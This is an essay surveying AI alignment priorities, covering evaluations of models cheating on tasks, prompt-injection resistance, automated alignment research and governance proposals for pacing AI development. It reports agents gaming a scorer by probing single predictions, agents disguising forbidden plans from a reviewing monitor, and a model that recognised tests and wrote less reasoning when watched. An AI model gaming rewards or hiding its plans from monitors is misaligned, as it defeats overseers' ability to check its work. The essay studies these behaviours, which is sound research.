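Models that do well on one kind of safety can do badly on another. Gray Swan tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

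TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents come across chances to cheat many times a day. Even at a rate of 0.8%, if each chance were independent, an agent would more likely than not have cheated at least once by its 87th chance.

Government testers have also found models cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable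 models cheat in more sophisticated ways and that they also cheat outside tests.

Alignment is clearly unsolved even for today's models. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that training choices matter a great deal, and that developers can make everyday cheating much rarer if they try.

### What these results can say about superhuman systems

These experiments all relied on people knowing what good behaviour looked like. Vaid knew which test was faulty, and Højmark and colleagues knew what the model had promised. People would be unable to check much of a superhuman system's work, so a model that had learned to cheat undetectably could score close to zero, as could one that had stopped cheating.

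All the data so far come from models that are still subhuman in important respects, and Irving thinks this evidence doesn't extend to models above human level. He expects a "phase shift" when models pass that level. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes, but afterwards models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

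An episode from Irving's time at DeepMind shows why he doubts that a model's good behaviour in one setting will extend to others. Around 2022, his team had a model called Sparrow that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but wrote horribly racist poems. Irving recalls debating the issue at blackboards in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew.

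Sparrow was a small, old model, and Irving grants that better models may generalise better. He also thinks the leading companies could succeed with their plans to give models a good character, have capable models help supervise others, and monitor models closely for signs of deception. But he objects that nobody has a strong argument that this combination will work, and that experiments on present models cannot provide one. At Resolution, he wants to use mathematical theory and small-scale models of the superhuman case to learn which methods would fail. Proving that a method faces a fundamental obstacle would be useful because companies could then stop relying on it.

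Although Irving holds this view, he thinks many alignment researchers should leave the companies that build the models. He argues that so many safety researchers already work at AI companies that one more adds relatively little, whereas governments have few people who can judge technical claims. Researchers inside government can work with national security agencies and advise policymakers directly. At AISI, Irving found that other governments listened more readily to a package of AISI's research and that of independent groups such as METR than they would have to those groups alone.

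Irving's advice applies to the next person to move, and he says it would probably be bad if everyone it addresses left at once. He also recommends nonprofits, and works at one. Like Dickens, he distinguishes between which problem is largest and where extra effort would do the most good.

### How likely misalignment is

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, is among those who think catastrophic misalignment is a real risk but not the default outcome. One reason is that failures will probably show up first in weaker systems, where developers can study and correct them. The cheating studies offer some support, because researchers caught the behaviour and some developers have made it rare. This reasoning is much weaker for a fast transition, which would leave little time between the first harmless failure and the first dangerous one.

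Part of the dispute is about the word "default". Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, takes it to mean what would happen if nobody took specific countermeasures. In that sense, the default outcome of a road trip is a fatal crash, because the car would crash if nobody steered. An AI takeover could be the default in this sense and still be unlikely.

Other people think unsolved alignment overrides every other concern. One critic of the paper puts the chance that superintelligence would take over at about 90%, and argues that the paper's other challenges matter only if people stay in control. Moorhouse answers that a danger that could ruin everything does not necessarily deserve all the effort. A car accident on the way to a wedding would ruin all the preparations, but couples do not spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. The critic replies that car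 accidents are unlikely, while the two disagree about whether an AI takeover is.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this number. Let *P* be the chance of an AI takeover. Work to prevent one matters in proportion to *P*, and work on everything else matters in proportion to 1 − *P*, since it pays off only if no takeover happens. If the two kinds of work are otherwise equally valuable, their ratio is

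*P* / (1 − *P*)

If *P* is 90%, preventing a takeover is nine times as valuable as the other work. If *P* is 60%, it is only one and a half times as valuable, and if *P* is 10%, the other work is nine times as valuable. People who disagree only about *P* can therefore reach opposite priorities, and no experiment so far can determine *P*.

Very high estimates of the risk from misalignment do not necessarily favour alignment research. One critic doubts that anyone can align a superintelligence, and so wants a global ban on building one. If alignment is impossible, alignment research is mainly useful for proving that. The case for technical alignment is most persuasive at intermediate levels of risk, where misalignment is likely enough to be worth preventing and researchers have a reasonable chance of preventing it.

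The critic is pessimistic partly because he thinks superintelligence would have to be safe to thirteen nines, or no more than one failure in ten trillion, and that the best current techniques do not reach three nines. Another commenter thinks the requirement is closer to one or two nines, arguing that the critic greatly overestimates how many chances an AI would get to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has a good way to measure this for systems that do not exist yet.

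### What aligned AI could not do for us

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a misaligned superintelligence would make other problems irrelevant, but they dispute the claim that an aligned one could solve the rest. They agree that some work can wait. For instance, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand is useful only until it does.

But some challenges will arrive before an aligned superintelligence can help with them. AI that can distort public debate may come before AI that can help govern it. A group could also use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. Others could not then use a later, aligned superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

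Other challenges arise late but have to be dealt with early. One example is reaching an agreement between the United States and China to share power, since a country that had already won the AI race would have no reason to sign. The same applies within a country. Nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain from AI, those people will have a reason to resist limits on their power.

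Some delays come from human institutions. Political terms usually last years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer, so today's choices partly determine who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect governments to make important agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last major agreement has stayed in force, nearly unchanged, for almost 60 years.

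Even the best AI advice is useless if governments can't get it or don't want to follow it. Procurement rules and privacy worries could keep officials from using advanced AI at a critical moment, but governments can prevent this by changing their rules and setting up secure systems in advance. Leaders who now choose advisers for their loyalty may also prefer an AI that flatters them. This is partly an alignment problem, since developers decide whether a model will tell a politician unwelcome things.

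The danger of an early power grab is the most convincing of these examples, because a power grab would be as hard to undo as an AI takeover, and aligned AI could make one easier to carry out. The power-sharing deal is less convincing, because a country with superintelligence might ignore a treaty it signed when it was weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard. One way might be to build AI systems that would keep to the treaty and that both countries could inspect, but that would require solving much of the alignment problem.

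Those who would put alignment first can fairly say that most of this list depends on alignment going well. That doesn't mean work on the list can wait until alignment succeeds, because institutions take years to build.

### Casper's case against alignment research

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, would go further than giving alignment a lower priority. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he would probably press a button that stopped research on aligning superhuman systems with their creators' goals. He nevertheless puts the chance of doom at 5% to 10%, supports a pause in AI development and works on safeguards himself.

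Casper thinks alignment is "sufficiently solvable" in practice and that the people in charge are the greater danger. A system that does what its creators want is safe only if the creators are careful and well-meaning. He expects that for every catastrophe caused by an unforeseeable accident at a responsible developer, 10 or 100 will be caused by people who ignored known precautions or wanted to do harm. He also thinks alignment research helps companies look responsible while they avoid harder questions about their business models.

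His most unusual argument borrows from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use by making steam power cheaper. Similarly, research that makes powerful AI less risky could lead companies to build and deploy more of it. If research halves the risk of each deployment, total risk still rises if companies more than double the number of deployments.

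Casper does not measure how strongly companies respond to lower risk. If competition pushes them to deploy almost regardless of the danger, safer methods will add few deployments and the total risk will fall. Stopping alignment research would then leave companies with the same powerful systems and fewer ways to control them. The argument also works better for frequent, moderate harms than for a takeover, which a single failure would be enough to cause.

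Casper's broader view assumes that change will be gradual. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, a danger that societies have to manage indefinitely, and does not expect everything to be decided in one decade. If he is right, courts and regulators can learn from each incident. If the transition took only a year, they would have little time to learn, and the reliability of the AI systems themselves would matter more.

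### Whether companies will fund alignment anyway

If AI companies will pay for alignment out of self-interest, everyone else can concentrate on problems that companies neglect. The argument that they will pay is that customers do not want software that lies to them or breaks the law, and no government is likely to tolerate a product that might destroy humanity. As models become more capable, the main barrier to selling them could become that companies cannot show they are safe. A company that wanted only to win the race would then have to invest heavily in alignment.

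The Gray Swan results partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and both companies sell agents to businesses that have good reason to want honest work. But models that cheat in more than half of the scenarios are also on the market, so customers are evidently willing to buy them for at least some purposes.

Casper's examples are more damaging to the argument. He points to a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to a dangerous degree in 2025. He also cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which praised Hitler and which people later used to make fake nude pictures of real people. He thinks researchers knew by the end of 2023 how to prevent all of these problems. The companies fixed them after a public outcry, so commercial pressure did work, but only once the damage was visible.

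Misalignment in a very capable system might not be visible in time. To customers, a model that merely produces what its grader rewards can look the same as one that shares its developers' aims. Companies can also use their best models for internal research without selling them, so there would be no customers to report problems. A company's leaders would still have a reason to prevent misalignment, because their own survival could depend on it, but they might underestimate the danger or decide that a rival's victory would be worse.

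Companies have a stronger commercial reason to fund alignment if doubts about safety are keeping them from deploying powerful systems. But in that case, progress on alignment will lead them to deploy many more of these systems, which is what Casper fears in the argument about steam engines. Anyone who relies on companies to pay for alignment should therefore take the risk of extra deployment seriously.

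Companies will probably keep paying to fix the failures their customers notice. They have less reason to look for failures that appear only when nobody can check the work, which matter most to the case for putting alignment first. Governments and charities can add more by funding research on these failures, including independent tests for grader-pleasing, than by helping to make chatbots more polite.

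## How much alignment research can be left to AI systems

Companies may not need people for most alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* argues that AI systems will have to do more of this work for safety to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers automating it an especially important use of AI labour, but one that can fail in several ways.

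How much alignment research AI systems can do largely determines how valuable people's alignment work is today. If OpenAI ran 2 million AI researchers, the low end of the estimate by Chan and colleagues, and put 1% of them on safety, those 20,000 would do as many days of work in about eight days as the roughly 600 human technical safety researchers do in a year. AI systems would then do most safety research, and it would happen late. A person who spends this year on a training method that an automated researcher will find in an afternoon gains the world very little, but working out how to tell whether the automated researcher's results are right makes all the later work more useful.

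If AI systems turn out to be bad at the hard parts of alignment research, people would have to do those parts themselves, and in a fast transition they would need to have started before it began.

### AI systems that vouch for their successors

The usual plan is to hand over alignment research in stages. People first become confident that one generation of AI agents is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Those agents then help gather evidence that the next generation is safe, and so on, with people doing a smaller share of the work each time.

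Leaving alignment research to AI systems is circular, because the systems must already be trustworthy enough to do research meant to make AI systems trustworthy. Starting with systems weak enough for people to check, and keeping each step small, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If each safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right and nobody discovers the wrong ones, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%.

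*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaving alignment research to AI agents could fail even if the agents are honest. It sets aside the more obvious fear, sabotage by an agent that hides its aims. The team, which was at AISI and includes Irving, worries that the research will look convincing but contain serious mistakes that nobody notices, leading a company to deploy a misaligned system believing it is safe.

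Human researchers make mistakes too, so the argument depends on AI mistakes being harder to catch. One reason is that developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers spot and leaves the ones they miss. Models also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it. And agents will produce far more research than anyone has time to read.

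Studies that are each correct can still lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if they all rely on the same assumption about how models work, and all fail if it is false, a 10% chance that it is false raises the chance that all ten miss the model to about 1 in 10. Copies of a single model are likely to share such assumptions because they have the same training and tend to reason the same way.

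In most sciences, later work corrects such errors, but it cannot do so if the first failure is irreversible. Human research has this problem too. Bowkis and colleagues plausibly claim that AI errors will be harder to find, but they infer this from how models are trained and do not measure it.

### What automated researchers have done

The experiments so far are more encouraging. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how nine AI agents at Anthropic worked on a miniature version of a central alignment problem: how people can supervise systems smarter than themselves. A small model stood in for the people and a larger one for the smarter system. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the larger model had to learn the task from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

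score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here *teacher* is the small model's accuracy, *student* is the larger model's accuracy after learning from the small one, and *ceiling* is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

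The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

IFP, an American think tank, describes this as a 97% improvement by the agents against 23% by the two researchers, on a similar time budget. The percentages are shares of a gap closed, and the budgets were similar only in calendar time, since the agents worked 800 hours in total. The agents could also invent methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones.

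The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some abused this. Some changed a single prediction and learned the right answer by watching whether the score rose. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen these tricks. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, though the best method also worked when they moved it to mathematics and programming problems. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly.

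Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave similar agents ten faults to fix, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to prompt injection. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

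The gains varied a lot. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that the best method closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking, 82% for deception and only 26% for flattery. The later version's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is a fair correction.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is good evidence that cheap trial and error works, but weaker evidence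 that the agents have better ideas.

Another test more closely resembled one generation of models aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training reached 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the comparison favours it, and nobody checked whether the gains would last through heavy further training on other tasks.

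Monitors detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these were harmless re-runs in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the system that reviewed it. None of the cheats became a reported result. But the agents were not trying very hard to escape detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring itself.

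### Research without a score

In both experiments, the agents had a numerical score that showed whether an idea had worked. Much of alignment research has no such score. Somebody has to judge whether the result of an honesty test on a small model applies to a much larger one, whether a hundred studies together justify deployment, and which problem to work on next. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks fuzzy, and the worst are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Capabilities research involves fewer fuzzy tasks, because a developer can usually measure whether a new model is better.

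The distinction matters because a score can make up for poor judgement. An agent with mediocre ideas can try 150 of them and keep the one that scores best. Wen and colleagues doubt whether automated researchers need good taste in ideas, as long as they try a wide enough range. Without a score, the agent can't tell which of the 150 results to keep.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements made after discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores were far apart. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%. The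 best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the test cannot rank models, and a score slightly below chance probably means nothing. The new models are far better than earlier ones at many other things, but this test shows no sign of improvement.

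There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 60% figure. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so it must have done much worse on the other 18. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. A deeper problem is that the answer key consists of human preferences, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them.

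*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that scientists went on to publish in the same field in 2026. The AI agents that wrote the proposals had read the field's literature up to the end of 2025. They were reasonably good at finding the directions that people pursued but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the agents had not simply seen opportunities that people overlooked.

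However, Chan and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. Experiments can eventually check those predictions. So models can beat people at judging research when the standard is experimental results, but they do worse than people when the standard is other experts' judgment. Models may be weak at exactly the questions that experiments cannot settle, or the experts' preferences may be a poor guide. Nobody has known correct answers to the most important safety questions to test against, so it is hard to find out which explanation is right.

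Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to train agents on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, though nobody can confirm that it has if nobody can grade the new tasks. The other is to break a hard question into parts that people can check, for instance by having two AI systems debate until a person needs to judge only one disputed point. Existing debate methods, however, do not deal well with pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions.

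Researchers can test these ideas now. For example, they could give non-experts AI help with questions that experts can already answer, and see which kinds of help lead them to the right answers. Early human work of this kind would remain valuable even if AI systems later do nearly all the research.

### Five years of capability, eighteen months of safety

Checking safety research takes time, and the delay matters most when everything else is fast. Suppose a company could slow down for six months before a rival caught up. Its AI systems make capability research ten times as fast but safety research only three times as fast, because people have to check the safety work. In six months, the company would complete five years of capability research and a year and a half of safety research, measured at today's pace.

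A threefold speed-up does not require much human involvement. If people must do a share *h* of the work at their usual pace and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/10)

When the human share, *h*, is 26%, this comes to about three. Even AI that worked instantly would raise the figure only to 3.8, while reducing *h* to 10% would raise it to 5.3.

Whether the company's safety research keeps up depends on how much of it each step in capabilities requires. The table assumes that a year's worth of capability progress needs a year's worth of safety research. The last column shows how long the company could keep improving capabilities before it had to spend the rest of the six months on safety alone.

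| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Capability research in six months | Safety research in six months | Time before capability research must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3 times | 5 years | 1.5 years | 1.8 months |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 5 years | 2.6 years | 3.2 months |
| 10 times | 10 times | 5 years | 5 years | No stop needed |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | No stop needed |
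| 3 times | 5 times | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | No stop needed |

The last row is possible because, if a shortage of chips holds back capability research, safety research that needs only small experiments could overtake it. The agents in the experiment on ten faults got useful results from half an hour on one chip. But Chen and colleagues expect alignment to progress more slowly than capabilities, because the harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Researchers would then need many long runs to study them.

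The required ratio could also be wrong. If a year's worth of capability progress needs only three and a half months of safety research, the company in the first row is doing enough. But if more capable systems are harder to align, safety research is not enough even when it moves as fast as capability progress.

A company can move from the first row of the table to the third by dropping the human checks. It would then nominally have five years' worth of safety research, but of the kind in which Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors. To move down the table without dropping the checks, it needs better checking tools. In this example, a tool that cut the human share from 26% to 10% would add more than a year's worth of safety research within the six months. A year of ordinary safety research beforehand would add about the same amount, but it would cover only one company's worth of problems,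 and only those that people can already foresee.

### Handoff

The human share of alignment research could eventually fall to almost nothing. Handoff is the point at which people leave the management of AI development, including its safety, to AI systems. The AI Futures Project's alignment roadmap describes how a cautious company with a lead of one to twelve months might reach handoff.

The roadmap begins with preparation, while AI systems are still too weak to cause a global catastrophe on their own or to transform safety research. The next stage starts when AI roughly triples the effective labour going into AI research. From then on, the company must treat deliberate deception by its systems as a serious possibility, and it works to contain them while getting as much safety research out of them as it can. It then pauses the development of general capabilities and uses most of its lead to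 make its existing systems fit to take over. After the handoff, those systems build their own successors and make the strategic decisions.

The pause should begin once the systems are capable enough to run both AI research and the accompanying safety work, provided they can also be made trustworthy. Before the handoff, they must be aligned, wise and competent enough to produce successors that are better in all three respects. The company must also have some of its lead left, so that the systems do not have to rush. In the first row of the table, the pause would last 4.2 of the six months, leaving less than two in reserve.

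The weak results on judging research are a problem for this plan. If models learn to judge safety research long after they learn to improve capabilities, they will qualify for handoff only when they are already very fast at capability research and harder to contain. The company would then have to pause earlier, when its AI helpers are less capable, or accept more risk before the handoff. It could also hand over the research without deciding to, if its staff kept approving work they no longer had time to read.

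Short timelines have already begun to change what people work on. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to safety work that can prove useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* also gives a practical reason for the move: a complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production.

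The change makes sense if automated researchers will soon be able to take up the longer project, because people will first need some way to see what those researchers are thinking. If the transition took twenty years and the full explanation needed that much human work, the change would be a serious mistake. The team does not yet consider the new tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard, so a company that reached the pause today could not depend on them to decide whether its systems were ready.

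## Governance that slows or steers AI development

Alignment research, vaccine production and law-making all have to fit into the time the transition allows. The distinctive claim for governance is that it can change how much time there is. A rule that slowed AI progress would give every other preparation more time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability is four years of progress away at today's pace, and that building a defence against it takes three years. If AI research becomes ten times as fast, the capability arrives in less than five months. The defence will be ready first only if progress averages less than 4/3 of today's pace. In general, if the danger is *D* years of progress away and preparing for it takes *T* years, the highest safe pace, as a multiple of today's, is

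*D* / *T*

In this example, progress could still be a third faster than it is now. But if nobody starts on the defence for a year, *D* falls to 3 and the limit falls to today's pace.

AI companies and researchers call this kind of limit "pacing". On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society may need more time, but that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone down together (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

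OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On the day it came out, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. These shares are too small to show what a typical employee thinks. The letter is better evidence that several of the people who direct the research think they may need a way to slow it down.

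Pacing works only if people outside the companies know how fast research is moving. It also requires a threshold that triggers action, a limit that applies beyond that threshold, and a way to check that rivals observe the same limit.

### Seeing inside the companies

A government cannot control the pace of research it does not know about. Companies use their best research systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research without any outward sign, as Chan and colleagues point out. Existing law does little about this. The California and New York laws require developers to publish risk policies that cover internal models, but they don't require developers to disclose how much of their research they have automated. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face hack.

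Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies make standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would show how a company divides its research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, and having them would help to settle the dispute about it. The reports would also include figures that help to detect an acceleration as it begins, such as the fraction of research contributions that come from AI systems. Companies would also report how they supervise these systems and what goes wrong.

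IFP would leave most of the technical figures to voluntary disclosure. It wants legal duties only for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and documents describing how a model should behave. It hopes that employees and industry bodies can bring back the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of GPT-3. That seems optimistic, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic redacted. Companies often have commercial reasons to hide the figures that outsiders would need to judge how close an intelligence explosion is.

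Written reports also depend on their writers' good faith. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a careless developer couldn't easily game. An auditor who works inside the company is harder to fool. Chan and colleagues cite as examples the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the federal office that supervises banks. Amodei proposed something similar in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would give an outside team permanent, employee-like access so that it could check both the finished models and how the company trains them.

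Both leading companies have started to embed outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Mowshowitz calls the original commitments excellent but thinks that neither company has fully kept them, because both have intellectual property to protect. A more basic weakness is that the scheme is voluntary, so either company could end it and other developers can decline to join.

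Congress could make some of this compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover unreleased models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. Congress has passed neither of these bills, nor a May 2025 bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

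In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes principles for a federal law. He wants independent audits of risk reports and freedom for states to pass stricter rules in most areas. He also thinks a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

### Thresholds and the limits behind them

With visibility alone, people could watch an intelligence explosion but not intervene. IFP's version of pacing adds a conditional rule. Experts first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and how far a company can take them before the risk becomes unacceptable. If a company crosses that threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and researchers to other work. That work could spread the benefits of existing AI, for instance by serving more customers or building medical applications,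 or it could make further automation safer, through alignment research or better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

A rule that applies only once a company reaches a threshold could help people with different forecasts agree. People who expect AI-driven research to fade think no company will reach the threshold, so they give up little by accepting the rule. It would also give people who expect explosive progress a way to slow it. IFP adds that progress under such a rule could still be much faster than today's.

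The proposal is still indefinite because its thresholds do not exist yet. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI agency, to draft them. IFP leaves open whether they should measure the speed of research, particular capabilities or something else, and crossing a threshold would only prompt the government to consider acting. Companies' own thresholds are not comparable. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of twelve leading companies have set levels at which a model requires extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark.

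Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, doubts that policymakers could design good standards now. He signed the employees' letter anyway. He wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

Recent safety tests support his doubt. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez reports that when outside testers examined OpenAI's model Astra, it recognized about half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. They told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. There would have been no reliable test for enforcing a legal standard that required proof of safety.

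The computing power used to train a model is much easier to measure, but a limit on it soon goes out of date. IFP thinks training may be becoming at least ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years, a training run just under a fixed limit would produce a model that would have needed 100 times as much computing power when the limit was set. Regulators would have to either keep lowering the limit or restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

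Thresholds would also have to trigger action early. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today and officials needed three months to confirm that a company had crossed a threshold and respond, the company would by then have made another two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The threshold therefore has to be set at least that far short of the danger, when evidence of the danger will still be weak. This is a good reason to draft thresholds now and revise them often. Ball's doubt is a much stronger argument against making today's drafts binding than against preparing them.

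Chan and colleagues list several limits that could apply beyond a threshold. A government could bar a company from expanding its automated research until robust monitoring is in place, or cap how far capabilities may rise in a given period. It could also work out with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research jobs without stopping other work.

Without a binding limit, a threshold depends on each company being willing to fall behind its competitors. Companies sometimes hold back. When OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it stopped its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. But as Rodriguez notes, OpenAI has stated in its rules since 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

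In his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He sees them as a stopgap until companies' safety policies become mandatory conditions for further development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He wants outside enforcement because people can stay in the race even when they think it is reckless.

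Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and calls for a slower rate of improvement now. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal. A leading company can gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Rivals that agree to slow down together may also break competition law unless the government allows it.

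Chan and colleagues warn that governments could also abuse this power, because badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it favours. A published threshold that applies to every developer leaves less room for this abuse than case-by-case permission. Auditors would still have to decide which developers had crossed the threshold, so they would need to be independent of both the companies and the officials.

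### Checking that rivals comply

A US law can bind US companies, and be enforced through lawsuits, but it can't bind developers in China. IFP estimates that China is about eight months behind. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, the gap would close in 16 months. Tighter chip controls could extend the lead, but a country that slows down alone will eventually lose it if its rival keeps going. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that Chinese developers would advance the frontier much if they caught up.

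For an agreement to last, each side needs to check that the other is complying. IFP describes several methods. Meters on a data centre's power supply could give clues about whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Secure hardware in the chips could confirm particular facts about their use without revealing the rest. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of a data centre's jobs to see whether the results match what its operator declared. They could also have a trusted AI system read sensitive files and report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, then erase the system's memory.

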